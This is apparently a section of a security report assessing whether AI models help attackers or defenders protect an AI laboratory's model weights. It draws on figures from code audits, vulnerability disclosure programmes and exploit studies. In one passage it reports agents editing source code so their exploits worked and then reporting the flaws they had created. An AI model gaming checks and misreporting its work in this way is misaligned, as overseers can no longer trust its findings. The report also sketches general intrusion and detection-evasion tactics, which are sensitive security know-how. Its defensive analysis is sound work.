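The saying about a single flaw describes getting in. Stealing weights takes several further steps, and at each one the intruder may set off an alarm. Here the asymmetry runs the other way, because the intruder has to avoid every alarm and the defender needs only one to work. If an intruder must take five steps, each with a 20 per cent chance of detection, the chance of staying unseen throughout is

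0.8^5 ≈ 0.33.

A weak alarm at each step thus catches two intruders in three. Raising detection to 45 per cent per step would catch 95 per cent of them. To cut the attacker's chance of finding a flaw to 5 per cent in the earlier example, the defender would have to leave less than one flaw out of 200. Moderate improvements in detection can therefore help more than great effort to find the last few flaws, provided that the alarm comes before the weights are stolen, that someone acts on it, and that it is not lost among false alarms.

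Most flaws also give an attacker less than the saying suggests. Across all their experiments, Kim and colleagues found 146 distinct flaws that survived nine months of updates, but only 21 could let an attacker run code or gain privileges. The rest leaked information or crashed the machine, which may help an intruder but rarely gives control without a second flaw.

In the running example, an attacker who has a 65 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw and then a 33 per cent chance of staying unseen succeeds about 21 per cent of the time. This figure should not be used in the formula for repeated attempts at the start of the report, because that formula assumes the attempts are independent. Ten independent attempts would succeed at least once in about 91 per cent of years. But an attacker who has not found a flaw fails on every attempt, so ten attempts with the same flaws would succeed at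 least once in only about 64 per cent of years. An attacker who is caught can also lose the use of the flaw, because defenders may work out how the attacker got in and fix the flaw.

Detection at each step can also be less independent than the calculation assumes. An intruder using a real employee's account may look normal at every step, and one who switches off the logs at the first step is invisible at the other four. If one model monitors all five steps, a disguise that works at one may also work at the rest. Suppose that half of intruders are never detected, while the other half have a 40 per cent chance of being detected at each step. The average detection rate is still 20 per cent per step, but the chance of staying undetected through all five rises from 33 to 54 per cent.

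When attempts tend to fail together, the side that needs only one success is worse off. This helps a laboratory if attackers' models miss the same flaws as its own models, because the attackers are then less likely to find a flaw the laboratory hasn't found. But a laboratory needs only one alarm to detect an intruder, so it is worse off if its alarms all miss the same one.

### When both sides have better models

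Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that increased investment by both sides favours attack at first and defence later. The 200-flaw example can reproduce this pattern. If each side finds any given flaw with probability *x*, independently of the other, the probability that the attacker finds it and the defender misses it is *x*(1 − *x*), which is small when *x* is close to 0 or 1.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Average number that only the attacker finds | Chance that there is at least one |
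|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1% | 2 | 86% |
| 50% | 50 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 2 | 86% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% |

Better models help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that. But the risk doesn't fall noticeably until the defender finds far more than half. When each side finds 90 per cent of the flaws, an average of 18 are still known only to the attacker.

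Today's models are probably still in the upper half of the table for large compiled software. GPT-6 Sol found 37 of the 228 flaws that Microsoft later fixed, about 16 per cent, although a determined defender would spend far more than the study did. A laboratory reading its own source code should do better. The table also understates the defender's chances where the two sides tend to find the same flaws. It does not account for the defender's head start, which lets the defender reach a given find rate before the attacker.

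*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* bases its verdict on the errors that AI models make and the time and resources that defenders need to deploy repairs, as well as on the argument that an attacker needs only one flaw. Attackers can tolerate unreliable tools because they value scale, but defenders of critical systems cannot.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) disputes such claims with an experiment in which AI agents competed in contests, each side attacking its opponent while protecting its own machines and keeping them running. Once the scoring counted those constraints on defenders, attack and defence came out close to even. This is useful evidence against a large built-in advantage for attackers. But contest machines are far smaller than a laboratory's network, and organisers normally plant only a limited number of flaws, so a defender can realistically hope to fix them all.

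The argument about the cost of failure applies fully to a single well-funded laboratory, because the laboratory cannot recall stolen weights. The argument about unreliable AI applies less to searching code for flaws, because a false report wastes an engineer's time but does not shut anything down, and the laboratory can run the search again. It applies much more to automatic responses, where a mistake could lock staff out or stop a service. Slow repair is mainly a problem in suppliers' software, because a laboratory can change its own code without waiting for anyone.

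Arguments about scale also apply poorly to a laboratory. Cheap automation helps a criminal who can attack thousands of organisations and profit from the weakest. A state that wants one model's weights gains less from attacking many organisations and can spend its whole budget on one target. The laboratory therefore cannot count on staying safe just by being better protected than other organisations.

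These calculations also all assume that both sides see the same code. In tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol found 37 per cent fewer flaws without the labels that name a program's functions, and 67 per cent fewer without the tools that turn compiled code into something readable. They ran each condition only once. If an attacker's find rate in the first example fell by the same two-thirds, from 10 to about 3.3 per cent, the chance of finding at least one of the ten remaining flaws would drop from 65 to about 29 per cent. The reduction may be larger for a laboratory's private services, because an outside attacker often lacks even the compiled program. There is no such reduction for the open-source components that the laboratory uses.

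## How well do models find and fix flaws in a laboratory's own code?

The calculations so far assumed that the defender finds flaws at a given rate and fixes every one it finds, but most of the work comes after a model reports a flaw. OpenAI has given the most detailed figures of any laboratory. It declared an internal "code red" in 2026 and assigned more than 250 people to work across over 100 service areas. The company is turning this sprint into a continuous operation that it calls the Defense Factory. Agents do a growing share of the routine work, while people decide what the agents may change, handle exceptions and review consequential changes.

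### From an inventory to a tested repair

The process begins with an inventory of systems. OpenAI's agents compare cloud records, deployment settings and lists of service owners, then link each entry point that outsiders can reach to the code behind it and the team responsible. A server missing from this inventory will probably go unchecked in every later step.

Models then search the code, but pointing a coding agent at a repository (a project's store of source code) and asking for flaws works badly. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, audited its own code with Claude Mythos Preview. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimates that one session on 100,000 lines usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a per cent of the code before the model's working memory fills up. Cloudflare instead runs about fifty agents at once and gives each a narrow task, such as looking for one type of attack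 in one component. The agents also need a threat model, a description of who might attack the system and which parts of it trust which. At the security company Tenable, the most senior researchers write the threat model. Without one, according to Tenable's *30 days with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the model produces plausible but wrong findings.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, about its work with open-source projects, says that frontier models produce many false positives, or reported flaws that turn out not to be real. Dynamic validation removes many of them. An agent starts a copy of the service in an isolated environment, sends the input that should trigger the flaw, and watches what happens. The copy needs the right settings and supporting software, and OpenAI found that this setup limited how much it could validate. OpenAI creates a new environment for each run so that one test cannot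 affect the next.

Even a working exploit may not reveal a real flaw in the original code. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that agents would edit the source code to make their exploit work and then report the flaw they had created. Cloudflare now accepts a finding only with a test that triggers the flaw in the original code. A separate agent also tries to disprove each finding, and a different model later judges whether an attacker could reach the flaw in the live service.

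Agents that search overlapping code often report the same flaw in different words. Unless someone merges these reports, several engineers may investigate one problem, and the flaw count will be too high. Comparing every pair of Cloudflare's 13,841 pooled findings would take about 96 million comparisons. Ordinary software therefore picks out findings that touch the same files or functions, and a model compares only those.

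Each confirmed flaw then needs an owner who understands the service and has the authority to change it. At first OpenAI relied on people to find the right team. After it gave its agents service and ownership records, teams accepted 90.6 per cent of the assignments.

OpenAI's agents wrote all the patches in the sprint. They tested each one against a running service to check whether it closed the flaw and left everything else working. Cloudflare's agents run a test that should fail on the old code and pass on the new. A person at Cloudflare must still approve every patch, because a few early ones fixed the flaw but quietly broke something else.

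The last step is to retest the service after the patch goes live, because the patch may never reach some machines or may behave differently in production than it did in testing. Retesting is the least finished part of the Defense Factory. OpenAI has begun to check deployed fixes, but it describes the full retesting system as "proposed". It has also kept automatic reopening of failed fixes switched off while it works out how to allow for slow deployments.

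### What OpenAI's figures measure

On the first day of the sprint, OpenAI's teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues, the only result not given as a percentage. This is better evidence of how fast the company can act in an emergency than of how well its models find flaws. OpenAI probably knew about some of the issues already, because the inventory was still incomplete and the teams had begun by pooling existing reports.

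| Result | Share of what | What OpenAI leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 37% duplicates | All findings | The number of findings |
| 19.5% reproduced at runtime | Findings, perhaps after removing duplicates | How many it could not test properly |
| 0.81% false positives | Probably findings that passed dynamic validation | Their number, and who judged them false |
| 0.53% rolled back | Probably fixes that engineers had put into use | The number of fixes, and how long it tracked them |

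OpenAI does not publish any of the totals, but the percentages imply minimums. The smallest number of fixes that gives a rollback rate of 0.53 per cent is 187, with one rolled back. If the false-positive rate is a share of validated findings, there were at least 123 validated findings. The true numbers could be many times larger.

Going by the validation figures, about 195 of every 1,000 findings would reproduce. An engineer could trust those, since only one or two would be false. The other 805 would include false alarms, but also real flaws that the test environment failed to trigger. If only a tenth of the 805 were real, validation would keep about 193 real flaws and set aside about 80, or 29 per cent of those the models had found.

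The rollback rate has a similar gap. Engineers usually roll back a fix because it has broken something, so a patch that breaks nothing but leaves the flaw open would stay in place and count as a success.

These figures do not measure how many flaws the search missed, because they are all percentages of findings or fixes, which exclude unreported flaws. A laboratory whose models find 10 per cent of its flaws could publish the same figures as one whose models find 90 per cent. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a guide for other companies, recommends tracking "coverage", meaning which systems the agents can test, but includes no measure of missed flaws.

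### Other organisations' audits of their own code

Cloudflare and Tenable both received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and both sell security products, so they have reasons to present the work favourably. But Cloudflare publishes its totals. It began with more than 50 repositories and had scanned 128 by June 2026. Its agents had produced 20,799 raw findings, of which about 12,057, or 58 per cent, passed validation. Findings from another scanning system brought the total to 13,841. Cloudflare removed 5,442 as duplicates and set aside 1,154 as low-risk or assigned to the wrong repository, leaving 7,245 for its engineers.

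Duplicates made up 39 per cent of Cloudflare's pool, close to OpenAI's 37 per cent. The validation rates differ far more, at 58 per cent for Cloudflare and 19.5 per cent for OpenAI. This does not show that Cloudflare's models search better, because OpenAI's pool included reports from older tools and OpenAI could run only selected services in its test environments.

Most of the 7,245 flaws are not urgent. In a run on one repository that Cloudflare describes as typical, about 10 of 80 confirmed flaws are serious and exploitable. Cloudflare aims to patch these in live systems within five days and the rest within 15 to 20. A laboratory that could match these targets would finish well within a four-month head start. However, Cloudflare does not say how many of the 7,245 it has fixed, and it calls automated patching the newest and slowest part of its system. Now that flaws are found faster, the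 bottleneck is reviewing and installing repairs.

Searching is cheap by comparison. Tenable spent about $41,718 on 71 runs across 37 repositories in June 2026. The median run cost about $47, but the largest run cost just over $9,000. The UK government spent £13,000 on model use in a month-long trial across nine public organisations, according to its paper *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Participants made 407 findings, at about £32 each before staff time. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws. Other safeguards already covered some of the flaws.

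One of the government's findings was a kind of flaw that would matter to a laboratory. An outsider could post a specially written comment on a proposed code change to run commands on the machine that processed such changes. The outsider might then have stolen access keys and tampered with the software itself. The models were useful here because the flaw arose from a combination of steps that each looked harmless. But the trial covered only published code, so it did not test the advantage a laboratory gets from keeping its code private.

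Both the government team and Tenable stress how much their results depended on people. AISI used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its own cloud systems and likewise found that the methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive results. The number of senior engineers a laboratory can spare from building models may limit how well it can find and fix flaws.

Neither Cloudflare nor Tenable claims to know how many flaws it missed. Cloudflare says any such figure would be speculative, since nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real codebase, but it reports that one run finds only about half of the flaws that several runs find together. Each of Tenable's passes found half as many new flaws as the one before, and the company stopped after three.

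Overlap between passes gives a rough estimate of what remains. If two independent searches find *a* and *b* flaws, with *m* in common, and every flaw is equally easy to find, the total is about

*a* × *b* / *m*.

If two passes each find 100 flaws and 50 of these are the same, the estimated total is 200. Together the passes have found 150, so 50 remain. Tenable's halving pattern leads to the same total, because 100 + 50 + 25 and so on approaches 200. But the test by Simecek and colleagues showed that some flaws are harder to find than others. Flaws that a model cannot recognise will not appear in any pass, so this method estimates how many flaws the model could find with more attempts, and the code probably contains more than that.

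### What planted flaws can show

DARPA, the American defence research agency, planted 63 flaws in real open-source software for the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, so it could count the ones that the competing systems missed. Seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together they found 54 of the flaws, or 86 per cent, up from 37 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. They patched 43, which is 68 per cent of the planted flaws and 80 per cent of those they found. An organisation using only one of the systems should expect lower rates.

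Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested the software with an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds in huge numbers of altered inputs until something crashes. The fuzzer could find 34 of the 63 flaws without AI. The AI systems found 22 that the fuzzer could not, 15 of them in tasks that showed the systems a recent code change to examine. This suggests that models do well when directed to specific code, which is encouraging for automated review of new code.

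Many of the failures had mundane causes. Some systems ran out of disk space while preparing a very large program. One flaw crashed the software only on the second run, so systems that ran each test once discarded a valid demonstration. An audit like OpenAI's could lose real flaws in the same way during dynamic validation, and its false-positive rate would not include these losses.

The patches were less reliable than the automatic checks suggested. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple patching agents a demonstration of each flaw, then had two human reviewers examine every patch that passed all the automatic tests. The reviewers rejected 38 per cent of one agent's patches and 46 per cent of the other's. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others blocked one way of triggering the flaw but not another. The teams that finished first and second did better, with 84 and 79 per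 cent of their patches correct, but two other teams got less than a third right. Bad patches like these might never be noticed or rolled back, so OpenAI's low rollback rate is weak evidence that its fixes work.

Today's models should do better than these, since the two patching agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was several generations old by late 2026. But the organisers based most of the planted flaws on known historical ones, and the flaws remaining in a laboratory's code may be more unusual. A laboratory could get a more relevant figure by planting flaws in a copy of its own code and counting how many its models find. OpenAI's account includes no such test.

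### Models also write the code

An audit has to keep up with new code, much of which models now write. Google reports that agents write 75 per cent of its new code, according to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). Even if this code is as secure as what people write, a larger volume of it will contain more flaws to find.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI-written code is as secure as human-written code. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models wrote secure code in 56 per cent of tasks on average, a figure unchanged in four years of testing. The best of the newly tested models, GPT-5.5, reached 68 per cent. According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), each model completes a short function that has both a secure and an insecure solution, and Veracode checks the result for four types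 of flaw with its own scanner, which it also sells. The test measures models' habits more than the security of code that has passed a review.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) looked at real projects instead and found the opposite. Among code changes proposed on GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025, 2.9 per cent of those by AI agents contained a suspicious pattern, such as a password written into the code, compared with 4.6 per cent of those by people. Projects later reversed 6.1 per cent of the changes by OpenAI's Codex and 11.5 per cent of the human ones. Claude Code's changes contained suspicious patterns more often, at 9.5 per cent, but they were also about eight times as long as the others. These agents are now old, people may have given them easier tasks, and simple pattern matching misses many flaws. The study is still a good reason to doubt that AI agents' code is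 always less secure in real projects.

Flaws already in a codebase make new ones more likely. Sun and colleagues had agents write the same piece of code in two versions of a project. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other. Across 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, secure solutions were on average 35 percentage points less common in the insecure version. The models tested included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the problem persists in frontier models. The effect was much smaller when the neighbouring code belonged to a separate application, at about 3 points compared with having no neighbouring code. Warning the agents to be careful helped, but they still copied flaws from existing code.

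Repairing a flaw can also prevent later ones, because a flaw left in the code may serve as a template for others. But repairs can introduce flaws too. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) examined 675 security-related changes proposed by AI agents and found recurring weaknesses in them, including some that could let outsiders inject commands or reach files they should not.

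Automated review before merging could offset much of this. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to check their own vulnerable code, the agents recognised the flaw in 69.9 per cent of cases. Suppose that AI doubles a laboratory's output of code, and new flaws rise from 100 to 200 a month. If review catches 70 per cent of them and developers fix those, 60 a month remain. If the team halves its backlog every three months, the number of open flaws would settle at about 260 instead of 860. The benefit would be smaller if human reviewers already caught many of the same flaws, or if people checked less carefully because a model had looked first. Sun and colleagues tested only code they knew to be vulnerable, so their figure does not measure how often such a review would raise false alarms.

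A laboratory is also unlikely to run its most thorough scan on every change. Cloudflare's full scan of a complex repository can take hours, and its longest took just over 14. Cloudflare therefore runs full scans periodically and recommends smaller, cheaper ones for individual changes. Tenable also treats its deep scans as periodic. A flaw that the smaller scan misses can stay in live software until the next full scan, and attackers can look for it in the meantime.

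## Can flaws in other people's software be fixed in time?

A laboratory's staff use commercial operating systems and browsers, and its own programs rely on other people's open-source libraries. Anthropic says that much of its own infrastructure relies on the open-source projects it has scanned. A laboratory cannot repair a vendor's product without the source code. It can edit its own copy of an open-source library, but it must then reapply the edit to every later version, and it risks breaking code it does not know well. It therefore waits for someone else to fix most flaws in outside software.

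### From a private report to an installed fix

Someone who finds a flaw in another organisation's software usually reports it to the developers and keeps the details secret while they work on a fix. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. Anthropic follows the convention of publishing the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The wait after a patch gives users time to install it.

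Stenberg (2025), who leads development of the data-transfer program curl, describes the project's first steps in handling a reported flaw in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Reports went to seven experienced maintainers, one of whom replied within an hour on average. The team then took from hours to several days to decide whether the flaw was real, and dismissed most reports at this stage. For the rest, the team and the reporter agreed on how severe the flaw was and worked out a first patch.

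The patch then has to go into a release, makers of other products that contain curl have to adopt that release, and users have to install it. The security company SRLabs argues that a count of flaws found is not an outcome until their fixes have passed through these stages.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest public test of how well this process copes with AI. The company announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation among them. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In August the Apache Software Foundation used the model's successor, Mythos 5, to scan 230 of its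 repositories in three days, according to its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026). That month Anthropic also let its business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive findings and suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions.

The partners search their own software. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model considered high or critical in severity. Anthropic does not say how many of these flaws had been checked by people or fixed by the partners, though it reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

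Anthropic gives fuller figures for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By the same date, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these, judging 1,587 to be real and confirming 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, and maintainers had patched 75.

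Anthropic (2026) also publishes running totals of flaws of every severity. The May figures below come from Anthropic's May update, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic*, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
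| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Of the 5,087 findings that maintainers had received by November, 3,225 came directly from Anthropic without outside review, and some of those may be false.

Between the two dates, Anthropic sent maintainers 3,491 more reports and counted 532 more patches, a ratio of more than six to one. Even if Anthropic had stopped reporting in November, maintainers patching at the same pace would have needed almost four years to fix the remaining 4,458 flaws. This estimate overstates the danger, because maintainers will reject some reports and decide that other flaws are not worth fixing. Anthropic may also miss patches that projects release without an announcement.

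Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can't include the 455 of 530 flaws that were still unpatched, so it may understate how long patching takes.

### How far the critics are right

When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, it claimed that the model had found thousands of severe flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that this was an extrapolation from 198 reports that contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in about 90 per cent of those reports.

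The May review answers much of this objection. It covered almost nine times as many reports and found that 90.6 per cent described real flaws, though reviewers confirmed only 62.4 per cent as high or critical. If the same share holds for all 6,202, there are nearly 3,900 serious flaws, so "thousands" was probably right. However, the reviewing firms work for Anthropic, and they count a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer will not fix it.

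Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has since criticised Glasswing's results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. It also traces 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws (CVEs) to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and finds that attackers have exploited two of them.

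The ledger probably doesn't yet include all the repairs. Anthropic's own dashboard lists 629 patches, and Garrity found twice as many published CVEs as the ledger has fixes. Even so, 629 is only an eighth of the reports maintainers have received. The low number of exploited flaws may mean either that the flaws were of little use to attackers or that maintainers fixed them in time.

The ledger lists about 1,650 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as repeats of the company's own findings. Garrity also cites these duplicates as a sign that other people find the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. They show only that Anthropic counted some flaws more than once, which is a fair criticism of its totals.

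Maintainers provide an independent check on Anthropic's findings. In October the company launched OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects on request and leaves maintainers to verify the results. In November it sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team confirmed five, all of low severity. Of the rest, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

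These results are consistent with the May review, because Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 as low and curl had recently become stricter about what it accepts as a vulnerability. Stenberg thinks the reports are of high quality but far too often label bugs as vulnerabilities. In a weekly letter of 14 November 2026, he says he joined the programme because Anthropic had found a recent high-severity flaw in curl.

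Some models stopped finding flaws in curl while some remained, as in the Windows study. In late August, Stenberg said that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in curl. Within days, a system sold by AISLE found six more vulnerabilities, according to the company's own account, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026).

### Maintainers set the pace

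On 8 October, Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate" what its models found, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). OSS Scanner eases that bottleneck by passing the checking to maintainers, who were already overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic earlier in the year to slow down.

The strain has changed how the curl project handles vulnerability reports. OpenNET's *Проект Curl на месяц прекратит приём отчётов об уязвимостях* reports that the project stopped taking them from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with paid support, so that its maintainers could rest. For a week in October, it received about ten new reports a day. The project then decided to handle all flaws below high severity in public, from first report to fix.

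Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hopes that handling minor flaws publicly will encourage outsiders to help. They might also spot mistakes in a fix before its release, since researchers with AI tools already search each published fix for omissions and similar flaws. He admits that the policy gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a weakness, but accepts this because the most serious flaws stay private. Attackers targeting a laboratory that uses curl can therefore read about some unfixed flaws as soon as the maintainers do.

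Money may help maintainers sort reports and fix flaws. The Atlantic Council describes $12.5 million in grants for this work, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others funded in March 2026. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund, which it pays in credits for its models. Maintainers can use the credits to generate more draft patches, but someone who knows the project still has to judge them. Some of the patches that came with the 45 reports sent to curl were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the reports arrived, the curl team had not dealt with 11 of the 41 genuine problems.

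### A published fix shows where the flaw was

The lines of code that change in a security fix point to the flaw. Skilled people used to take weeks to work back from those lines to an exploit. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or longer to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

In June, Anthropic measured how far its models had shortened the time needed to turn a security fix into an exploit, as The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* reports. Given 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits in about 12 hours. The first was ready within an hour of the fix appearing in Firefox's public code, 18 days before users could get the repaired version, so even those who updated on the day of release would have been exposed until then.

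Closed source code slowed Mythos Preview less than one might expect. For 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the model had only compiled programs to compare, but it built eight exploits that gave full control of the machine. They cost roughly $2,000 each, according to The Hacker News' *N-day is Becoming N-Hour. Patching Faster Won't Save You* (2026). An intruder would also have to deliver such an exploit and avoid detection, which the study did not test. Restricting access to Mythos Preview does not remove the problem, because Ament and colleagues got similar results on Firefox with an open-weight model.

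Real attacks have followed the same pattern. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article from the venture capital firm a16z, describes one that began on 31 August. A single operator used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack a print-management program whose flaws had become public four days earlier. The agents compromised the first victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations.

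Attackers sometimes do not need a published fix to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an unpublished flaw when he knew only roughly what it concerned. In October, details of two flaws in the programming language PHP leaked early, and Amazon saw attempts to exploit them 12 hours before there was a fix. Coordinated disclosure depends on secrecy, and AI models may now be able to find a flaw from a leak too vague to help a human attacker.

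The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from nearly a year in 2021 to about a day in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) notes that this average covers only flaws known to have been exploited, so it does not describe a typical flaw. The 2026 figure is also biased downwards, because it does not yet include flaws from 2026 that attackers first exploit in 2027.

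The installation of fixes has not sped up to match. Verizon's 2026 figures, cited by The Hacker News, put the median time to fix a flaw that attackers are known to exploit at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Moody's puts the median at 87 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

An organisation is exposed if attackers can turn a released fix into an exploit before the organisation installs it. If a typical organisation takes 43 days to install a fix, cutting the time attackers need from 30 days to one raises its exposure from 13 days to 42. On these figures, a laboratory that installs fixes within a week used to have no exposure and now has up to six days, which is still far less than the typical organisation.

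### What the scanning does for the laboratory

When a laboratory repairs its own services, as OpenAI does in its Defense Factory, it controls every step from report to installation. Outsiders can't see the code before or after the repair, so the repair doesn't help them find the flaw. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its scanning product, Claude Security, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this was faster than its open-source work largely because the customers were fixing their own code. Some of those flaws may also have been easier to fix.

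Scanning outside software gives the laboratory early warning of flaws. If its model finds a serious flaw in a library, the laboratory can act before the maintainers respond by switching off the affected feature, patching its own copy or watching for attempts to exploit the flaw. Anthropic has promised to scan every open-source package it adopts in future, which should catch some flaws before they enter its systems. This is a benefit of privileged access, although it takes engineers' time and works less well for commercial products.

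The scanning also produces records that attackers would want to steal. Anthropic holds details of thousands of reported flaws with no known patch, and of others it has confirmed but not yet reported. Its public ledger shows only a coded fingerprint of each finding until disclosure. An intruder who reached the full records would gain a supply of zero-days, perhaps including some in software that Anthropic itself runs.

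Released fixes protect the laboratory once it installs them, but they also help attackers against any supplier that installs them late. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. At the start of November, with one month left of the shorter estimate, about seven in eight of the findings Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. In the backlog calculation for the head start, the laboratory could make up for a short lead by repairing faster. With outside software, it can speed up only its own precautions and the installation of fixes, because the maintainers decide when to release them.

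## Which ways into a laboratory can code auditing not see?

Even if a laboratory and its suppliers fixed every flaw in their software, an intruder could log in with a stolen password, use a permission granted too freely, or bribe a technician. The software would be working as its developers intended, so a model reading the source code would find no flaw. Many of the attack vectors in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* are of this kind.

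### RAND's list, sorted by what an auditor can observe

Code auditing best suits the first of RAND's nine categories of attack, running unauthorised code. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that this includes exploiting zero-days and flaws that already have a patch. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* lists two more categories, compromising existing credentials and undermining the access control system itself. RAND also has categories for physical access and for "human intelligence", which covers recruiting, deceiving or pressuring people.

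An auditor can find a weakness only where it leaves evidence. A missing check in a program is visible in the source code, and an excessive permission is visible in account settings, which engineers may have written as code or changed by hand in the live system. A flaw in a commercial product is in code that the laboratory usually cannot read. No file records that a help-desk worker can be talked into resetting a password, or that a chip contains a hidden circuit.

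RAND warns that separate categories can act as independent paths to the weights, so extra spending on one does not make up for gaps in another. Let *c* be the yearly chance that an attacker gets the weights through flawed code, and *r* the chance that one gets them by any other route. The chance of a theft is then

1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*).

If *c* is 10 per cent and *r* is 20 per cent, the total is 28 per cent. Auditing that cuts *c* to 1 per cent lowers the total to about 21 per cent, and even perfect auditing leaves it at 20 per cent. The formula overstates the total when an attack combines routes, because an intruder with a stolen password may still need a software flaw later. But if attackers who find the code well defended turn to other routes, *r* rises as *c* falls, and the total is higher than the formula suggests.

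### A five-step path for under £150

AI can do far more about settings and permissions than code auditing alone suggests. The best evidence is AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. It describes a two-week exercise in which the institute's staff used several frontier models to attack their own research platform, looking for misconfigurations, which are settings that give unintended access.

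The target was a staging copy of the platform, with the same defences as the live one but no real data. AISI assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine, as someone would after taking over a researcher's account. From there, the attacker tried to gain wider permissions, read other researchers' data or steal credentials.

The team tried three methods. In the first, a commercial coding agent reviewed the platform's source code. This produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" flaws, but many of the flaws were less serious than rated or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate trade-offs by the engineers, and others were problems that another part of the code already prevented. The review was easy to start, but it took more staff time than either other method because only the most experienced engineers could sort the results.

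In the second method, AISI put an autonomous agent inside the staging copy and told it to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. In the third, a security researcher directed the model, approved each action and followed the best leads by hand. Both methods found the same kind of weakness in how the platform kept its users apart. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other people's work and data without the victims doing anything. One model found this attack for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

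AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Reviewers tend to check settings one at a time, but a platform with 1,000 settings has a million billion possible sequences of five. An agent inside the system does not have to consider every sequence, because it can try an action, see what new access it has gained, and continue from there.

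Much of AISI's cloud set-up was written in Python, so the auditor had more code to read than it would at many companies, but AISI credits this discovery to the two methods that tested the running system. Code auditing can therefore miss a misconfiguration that the same models will find when used in another way.

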